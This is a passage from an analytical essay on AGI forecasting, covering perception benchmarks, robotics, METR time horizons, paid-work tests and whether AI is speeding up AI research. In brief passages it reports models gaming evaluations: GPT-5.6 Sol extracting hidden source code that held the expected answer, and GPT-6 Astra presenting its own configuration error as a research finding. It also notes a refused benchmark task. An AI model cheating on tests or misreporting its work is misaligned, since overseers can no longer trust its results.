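| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models when Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by cause, and 72% when Gemini 4 Carbon did. These shares partly reflect how many questions had pictures. Allowing for that, wrong answers were still at least 1.9 times as common on questions with pictures as on those without.

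Extra reasoning improved perception only slightly. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on mathematics and rules fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. This is likely because if a model misses a mug when it first processes a picture, reasoning longer in words will not help it detect the mug.

These are failures of perception, and they do not show that the models' words are meaningless. A model that counts five mugs when there are four can evidently recognise a mug. In 173 of the 303 counting failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. The exam's name makes the failures sound much worse than they are. Individual people answered the original question in each set correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single attempt. The selection of questions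 also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it, and kept a set only if at least three of four people had solved its original question.

People were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and rules, while models showed the opposite pattern. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also finds consistent weaknesses in models. But these weaknesses may not last. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16 points higher on vision than GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months older. The margins of error overlap slightly, but such a gain suggests that models can improve at vision through ordinary engineering, without a new invention.

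### Robots that learn by acting

Small errors in perception matter more when a system has to act on what it sees. Suppose clearing a table takes 50 visual judgements and a robot gets each one right 97.8% of the time, matching GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score on a single attempt. If the errors are independent, the robot will get all 50 right only about a third of the time. Most judgements in a kitchen are probably easier than questions chosen because models had failed them, but physical mistakes, such as dropping a mug, are harder to correct than a wrong answer.

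A body might make up for some weaknesses in perception, even if a mind does not need one to think, because a robot can move and look from another angle. Partly hidden or overlapping objects played a role in 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, and a leading model that failed one question usually got the three similar ones right. Looking at the same picture again would hardly help, since GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it needed just one correct answer in four attempts.

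The newest robot models also change the philosophical argument, because they have a much better claim to grounded concepts than a chatbot attached to a separate controller. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series are vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and produce movements. Their developers train them on language, pictures, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that this training selects some internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

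A robot can have grounded concepts and still be clumsy. *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang et al., 2025) lists the link between perception and action among five main unsolved challenges, and describes robotic systems as often relying on rigid controls built for one task. Developers also have far fewer records of robot movements than pages of text. A video of a robot making coffee in the kitchen where it trained is therefore weak evidence of general competence. A forecaster would learn more from Wozniak's version, set in a stranger's kitchen, especially if the robot also had to wash up and find where the mugs go.

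### Which forecasts depend on grounding

Grounding is central to whether a machine understands what it says, but observing the machine may not answer that question. Harnad could agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière on everything a model does and still disagree with them about whether its words mean anything. In *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, Harnad again treats understanding as separate from how well a tool works.

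Practical competence is central to physical work, and it can be observed. A system that could design a kitchen but not clean one could not replace a cleaner, even if it understood the words for everything in the room. Many office jobs need good perception but no body. An AI video editor, for example, must notice that a speaker's eyes are closed in one shot.

Mathematics and programming require neither perception nor experience of the physical world, because a model can work directly with numbers, proofs and files through text and tools. When a programming agent deletes a file and then checks that it is gone, its words are about as closely connected to the file as a human programmer's are. The models' success in these fields shows that great intellectual ability does not require experience of the physical world. Lacking that experience is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI could automate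 AI research, most of which takes place on computers.

If AGI means matching people at mental tasks, a good robot would be a moderate indicator of how near it is. Suppose, using invented figures like those for lifelong learning, that the probability that a robot can clean an unfamiliar home as well as a person is 0.4 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it is far. Such a robot would raise a 30% estimate that AGI is near to 46%, compared with 68% for lifelong learning. The increase is smaller because specialised engineering might produce a good cleaning robot while general intelligence was still far away. The absence of such a robot would lower the 30% estimate to 24%.

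### Would ungrounded competence fail in unfamiliar situations?

A defender of grounding can reply that models only seem competent because their training covers so many familiar cases. Harnad described programs that answered questions about a scene intelligently but could not tell that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. In the octopus thought experiment, the castaway's request for help with a bear was supposed to expose the same kind of failure.

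Kelly and colleagues found errors of this type in 8% of wrong answers, where the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle although a detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. But people do this too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty. The general form of the reply also conflicts with the evidence from mathematics, where models have proved new theorems, and with GPT-6's success at games it had to work out for itself. The reply is more plausible for physical situations that nobody has described in writing.

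A developer could test that narrower claim by training two models of the same size on the same text and giving one of them video and robot experience as well. Both would then answer text-only questions about familiar physical situations and strange ones, such as how to carry soup in a leaking umbrella. If both scored 90% on the familiar questions, but the text model scored 50% on the strange ones and the other scored 80%, the extra experience would clearly have helped.

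Finding out why would require a third model, trained on the same text plus detailed written descriptions of what happened in the videos and robot sessions. If that model also scored about 80% on the strange questions, the text model lacked information that words could supply. If it stayed near 50%, seeing and acting taught something the descriptions did not, and defenders of grounding would have much better evidence than they have now.

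## When the question is whether AI can do people's jobs

An employer has little reason to care whether a model's words are grounded, as long as the work gets done. But doing a job takes more than skill at each task in the job description. In November 2026, Patel complained that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be a video editor. To some extent, models can already do the separate tasks in that job, such as transcribing speech, finding a good quote, trimming a pause and writing a caption.

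### What a job requires besides its tasks

An editor has to do all of this hundreds of times without spoiling the video, work out what the boss means by "make it tighter", and know after a few months which jokes the audience likes. Most jobs also need reliability, judgement about unclear goals, and knowledge of a particular workplace.

A firm needs reliable results, but it can get them from an unreliable worker if something else catches the mistakes, such as a set of tests or a second reader. The worker, a colleague or a program must be able to notice errors.

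A firm can partly replace judgement by redesigning the work so that a manager writes a precise brief and the model carries it out. This is worthwhile when the same brief can be reused many times. For a one-off task, writing the brief may take as long as doing the work, because most of the difficulty is in deciding what to do.

Records, where they exist, can replace workplace knowledge, and so can training data when many firms need the same knowledge. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for the task. Patel answers that each lab prepares its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for one lab's slides and then another for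 that lab's next small task. A person learns both tasks from a few remarks by a colleague.

The faculties hardest to replace are noticing one's own errors, inferring what someone wants from incomplete instructions, and learning from a few examples in one place. Jobs with a visual product also need good perception. General knowledge, calculation and memory for facts are just as necessary, but models already have them or can get them from tools.

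Jobs can also disappear before any model can do a whole job. Suppose a company has five video editors, and software reliably takes over captions, sound levels and rough cuts, which fill 60% of their hours, but can't do the rest of their work. If the company makes no more videos than before, it needs only two editors.

### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known measure of how much work a model can do alone is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, runs the model on each task six times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

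chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the interval was so wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,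 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with these tasks included, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have a horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

If that rate continued, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. There are good reasons not to conclude that models could then do a year of somebody's job.

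METR's measurements are less reliable for long tasks. In January 2026 it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and most human times in the new set are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated this uncertainty, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

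Some models also cheat. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and that the model's horizon depended heavily on how the analysis treated this cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Most employers would consider a worker who did this less reliable, even if the answer was right.

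The tasks matter more for a forecast about jobs. Nearly all the tasks behind the earlier figures involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR bases task lengths on the times of people who start with no knowledge of the project, so a 40-hour task would take a new freelancer a week, while someone who had been there for a year might finish it in two days. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons.

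The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none they could use, but they rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. So judgement is improving as well, though there are too few such tasks to say how fast.

### Reliability over many steps

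A 50% success rate is too low for most employers. If a model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, it has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of getting ten steps right and a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 steps right. To get through 100 steps without an error nine times out of ten, it could average only about one error per 950 steps.

Checking changes these figures a great deal. Suppose the model, or something else, reviews each step and fixes every error it catches.

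| Errors caught and fixed | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 13% |
| Half | 90% | 37% |
| 90% | 98% | 82% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 98% |

If a check catches nine in ten errors, 100 checked steps carry the same risk of an uncaught error as ten unchecked ones. This is a large part of why models can write very long proofs in Lean, which catches almost every invalid step. So a modest improvement in noticing mistakes can help more than a large improvement in avoiding them.

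The check only helps if it does not have the same blind spots as the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for the research organisation Epoch AI. Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An agent also can recover from a mistake only if the step can be undone. It can rewrite a bad paragraph, but it cannot take back an email that a client has already read.

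It is usually also wrong to assume that errors are independent. If all of a model's errors fell in the same 2% of projects, it would complete 98% of 100-step projects without any checking. The evidence lies between these extremes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer can give the model the tasks it always gets right and keep the ones it always fails for people, but someone has to check every result on the inconsistent third. Kelly and colleagues found the same inconsistency on easy questions.

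As a rough estimate, if errors arrive at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of only 35 minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at much the same rate as the 50% ones, but it has too few short tasks to measure 99% horizons.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the horizon on real work is far shorter than METR's chart implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough because it converts scores on a general index of ability into METR's units, and some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Employees probably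 also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. Even so, many tasks would have to be impossible to explain a factor of 33, and METR had warned that its tasks were cleaner than real work.

In real work, the kind of task also seems to matter more than its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. At a constant error rate, that would imply an 80% horizon of around 50 minutes, three times Naam's estimate. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models, so short tasks of the kinds that agents do badly probably lower the 80% figure.

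### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, tests models on producing finished professional work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. It covers 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals compare the model's version with one by another professional, without knowing which is which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of cases. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

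GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this test from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, so the average project took about 25 hours and cost nearly $600. Human evaluators compare the model's work on each project with the professional's, and count the project as automated if a reasonable client would find the model's version at least as good.

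GPT-5.2's two scores differ so much partly because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. Much of GDPval involves producing documents, with the necessary information supplied, while many Remote Labor Index projects require the model to operate design software and look critically at the result. A forecaster who knew only one of the scores would badly misjudge how close GPT-5.2 was to replacing people.

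Scores on the index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Some of the increase came from a better scaffold, in which a second agent criticises each result as a demanding client would and the first agent revises it. The Center found that agents working alone rated their own output too highly.

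Two of the Center's other findings help show which faculties are missing. When it tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. Catching this requires opening the 3D file and inspecting it, and the judge was bad at using the software for the same reasons as the model that did the work. The Center also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the time horizon is a poor guide to this kind of work. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which takes a professional little time, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

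Hong and colleagues tested models on Epoch AI's regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and held them to the standard for staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next versions did not meet the standard either.

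A score of 65% could be further from acceptance than it sounds, or the remaining gap could close abruptly. Suppose a piece of work has to meet 20 requirements, and the model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65%, almost none of its work would be acceptable. At 90%, an eighth of it would be, and at 98%, two thirds, so most of the practical benefit would come from the last few points. Epoch has already seen this happen with one task, making basic charts, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got them right the first time.

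*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI will have most of its effect in a few of them. Its benchmark covers chip design, finance, biology and eight other valuable fields, and leaves out government and real estate. That choice is sensible for tracking what the most expensive models are good for, but the omitted fields are at least as important for judging when AI could do most people's jobs.

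### More code, but few more releases

AI should have changed programming more than any other work, since models are good at it and programmers adopted them early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

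Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

The doubling in the first study is less impressive than it sounds, because developers told to double their output can split one change into two, and a useless change may never be reversed. But the studies don't contradict each other, because a pull request is an intermediate product and a release is closer to what customers pay for.

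A gap of this size can be explained without a missing faculty. Suppose writing code made up 36% of the work behind each release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before. The whole process would then be 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3, times as fast, which matches the 30% that the study found. The other 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing changes, testing them with users and agreeing on a date. The 36% is chosen to fit the study's result, but it isn't an implausible share.

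AI probably did not speed up the rest as well in part because it isn't reliable enough. People have to review its code because they can't trust the model to have noticed its own mistakes, and they read that code no faster than code written by a person. Deciding what to build also takes judgement about what customers want, and reviewing takes knowledge of why the existing code looks the way it does. Models that were better at these things might remove much of the delay. Other obstacles would remain even with perfect models. For example, customers don't have time to try twice as many programs, as the flat downloads suggest.

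A common explanation for AI's limited economic effect is that firms are slow to adopt new technology. Patel called this "cope" in 2025 and borrowed Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants find work quickly, so machines with the same abilities would too. The programmer studies partly support Patel, because these developers had already adopted AI. The comparison with immigrants is weaker for regulated work. Even a skilled doctor who moves country may need years to requalify, and a machine can't yet hold a licence or be sued for malpractice.

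It should be possible to tell these explanations apart. If the main obstacle is that models are unreliable, releases should rise at existing firms as newer models arrive. If it is how the work is organised, new firms that build their whole process around AI should release far more than old firms using the same model.

### Why the video editor is harder to replace than the mathematician

A Millennium Prize problem has a statement that everybody agrees on and a solution that a program can check. It doesn't depend on where the model works or what it did last month. Mathematicians need extraordinary ability to solve such problems, and models turned out to have that ability.

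The editor's job is easier for a person but has none of these conveniences. No program can reliably tell a good cut from a dull one, so editing is hard to train by reinforcement learning. Editing also requires better perception than a proof does. One project in the Remote Labor Index was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Newer models matched the animation to the voiceover more smoothly, but even Fable 5's version would not have satisfied the client. That project was a single commission with a written brief, while a permanent editor also has to get better at pleasing a particular boss and audience, which was the core of Patel's 2025 argument about learning on the job.

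Patel's example is limited evidence because it is one employer's experience of one job, and a podcast with a distinctive style is harder to edit than a training video. Patel claims more broadly that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. Given the GDPval results, that is too strong if it refers to separate tasks, but it seems about right for whole jobs. Patel also points out that IT makes up 1% of the economy, and well-specified coding only a small part of that, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from programming.

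### When AI might surpass the best professionals

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

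The milestone covers every profession, so AI could surpass top lawyers, accountants and programmers in 2030 and still not reach it until 2045 because it fell short of top head teachers or film editors. The system would need all the faculties that are hard to replace, including reliable perception and judgement about other people, at the level of someone in the top tenth of the profession. It would not need a body, and no employer would have to adopt it. These criteria make the milestone closer to matching the human mind than to economic definitions of AGI, such as outperforming people at most valuable work.

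Whether doing people's jobs requires lifelong learning depends on how we compare the machine with the professional. If both get a written brief for an unfamiliar client, as in GDPval, a system with frozen weights and good notes might do better. If they each spend a year in the same office first, the professional will have learned a great deal that nobody wrote down, and the machine would need some way to learn it too. Forecasters who imagined the first comparison should have given earlier dates than those who imagined the second.

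The forecasts also predate GPT-6, whose success at unfamiliar games would have been relevant to them. Patel thinks today's models can't do most jobs but now expects superintelligence by 2030, because models might automate AI research first and then invent the learning abilities that an editor needs.

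## When the question is whether AI can automate AI research

If current systems can do AI research, that research might produce the faculties they lack. A forecaster who waits for lifelong learning before expecting AGI would then get very little warning.

### Why Patel's forecast changed

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly come in 2027.

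Eleven days later, Patel still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, which was the core of the 2025 argument for a longer wait. But in 2025 Patel asked when an AI could learn any white-collar job, whereas the new forecast depends on when AI can do one job, AI research, which produces better AI.

The argument has four main premises. First, models are extremely good at verifiable tasks, whose results a program can easily check. Second, AI research consists largely of such tasks, so models should match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Third, automated research will then make as much progress in a single year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Fourth, this progress will be general, so it will also give models abilities that only people have now. Someone who gave each premise an 80%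 chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a 41% chance.

Patel first points to signs that AI is already speeding up research. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The first figure is spending, and the second depends on what Anthropic counts as leading, so neither measures how much faster the research went.

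### Mathematics as a preview

The evidence that changed Patel's mind most came from mathematics. In 2024, models could solve almost none of the problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though some people suspected that nobody had tried those problems or that similar solutions already existed. By October a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

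These results are evidence about reasoning combined with broad knowledge. Patel thinks models succeed by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields and persisting far longer than a person would. The results show how quickly a model can go from school level to the top of a field when it can check its answers, but they show very little about long-term memory, such as whether it would remember a meeting from the previous week.

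The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and he sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel answers that a model solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand, so inventing group theory mattered more to them than settling a long list of conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they will use one that does even if nobody can explain why it works.

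Patel's example is the transformer. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers knew that attention, a way for a network to weigh different parts of its input, could carry information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, one of the field's largest advances came from combining existing ideas, which models do well. But it would also mean that the whole field had those ideas for two years without seeing how to combine them, and a combination always looks easier in hindsight.

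Ord's objection is weaker for improvements to an existing recipe, where a company can train two small models and keep the better method. It is stronger for a faculty such as lifelong learning, because researchers disagree about what the right problem is. Feedback on a new concept can also be very slow. Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, covers conceptual breakthroughs whose value took up to a century to confirm.

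### Defining success before optimising it

A computer can check a proof because a mathematician has already stated the theorem. Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, argued that AGI has no comparable statement to check against. Before a system can improve on a metric, someone must define the metric so that the system can't cheat. Wu thinks that turning vague concepts into such metrics is most of the work of making AGI.

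Patel replied that researchers already have good metrics. One is pretraining loss, measured on text the model has not seen. Others include how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel also said that advances on one metric tend to carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

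Wu's point still matters because a system can reach a target that researchers chose to represent human-like learning and still lack much of what they wanted. For example, GPT-6 has a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a fairly good version of the video-game metric, but still can't do Patel's video editing.

Pretraining loss is harder to game. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses OpenAI published for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

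A model's final pretraining loss is some evidence of how much it has learned by the end of pretraining. It does not isolate learning efficiency, because more data or more chips can also lower the loss, and it does not show whether the model can learn anything once it is in use.

The sudden improvement may not have come from AI doing research either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research all at once, and had plenty of spare computing power for larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around the start of the acceleration as two years of research coming to fruition. The explanation also fits the graph well, since loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI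 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

Pretraining loss also misses some large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An automated researcher that kept only changes that lowered pretraining loss would have rejected the step from GPT-4o to o3. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the improvement in OpenAI's loss accelerated, but two capability indices show no matching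 acceleration. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Patel is right that parts of AI research have excellent metrics, but no existing metric covers the whole goal, as Wu says. Automated research will probably progress fastest on whatever companies already know how to measure.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that models are speeding up AI research comes from a METR investigation. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

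METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

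Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration in its capability index seemed to come from reasoning models, so a benchmark trend can become steeper without AI doing much of the research.

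Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The evaluators had access to it, so their judgement is worth more than a guess by someone who did not.

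The assessment tests whether the faculties that models already have, mainly programming and reasoning about well-specified problems, are enough to speed up research even though models learn poorly on the job. METR concludes that they probably are, but the assessment does not isolate any one faculty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

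Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computation and partly because researchers find more efficient methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computation grows at its usual pace, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same experimental computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times, then raises the estimate to around ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

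Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much of the credit. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but companies also need chips to test ideas. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a good reason to buy more of them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

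By this formula, tripling the pace with the same chips takes about 7.4 times as much labour. With twice as many chips, it takes only 4.2 times as much. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of the acceleration is below half. The distinction between labour and chips matters more for predicting the next few years than for describing the past one, because a company can copy an AI researcher in minutes but needs much longer to build a data centre.

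### Choosing experiments

If chips are scarce, a good researcher needs few experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from programming. The model being tested described experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed agent using Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included choosing training data and training small language models. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

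Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model had a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

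The multiplier had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, while the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that scores 100 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, although it was only five points ahead of the expert then. The multiplier is the better guide to how far a fixed supply of chips will go, but the final score better measures the quality of the resulting work.

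TasteVal is relevant to planning and to learning from a few results within one session. It also shows that Claude Fable 5.1 is weak at noticing its own errors. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied across repeats of the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could mistake random variation for an improvement.

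The tasks were also easier to check than most research. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measure of success. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts always had the scoring method, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people who also lacked it. Still, the models seem to have lost about half their efficiency without the scoring method, which is the situation Wu described.

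In TasteVal, someone else had already chosen the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing the choice of problem by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Over 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the verdict of experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. A proposal the experts disliked might still have worked, but the low score supports Ord's view that models are worse at choosing questions than at answering them.

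Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. Naam found that the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents could reliably finish grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends predicted. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described the effect in the discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A model may write far more code than a person, he said, but that doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because work stalls where the model has poor judgement or can't check itself well enough.

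### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at around 20%.

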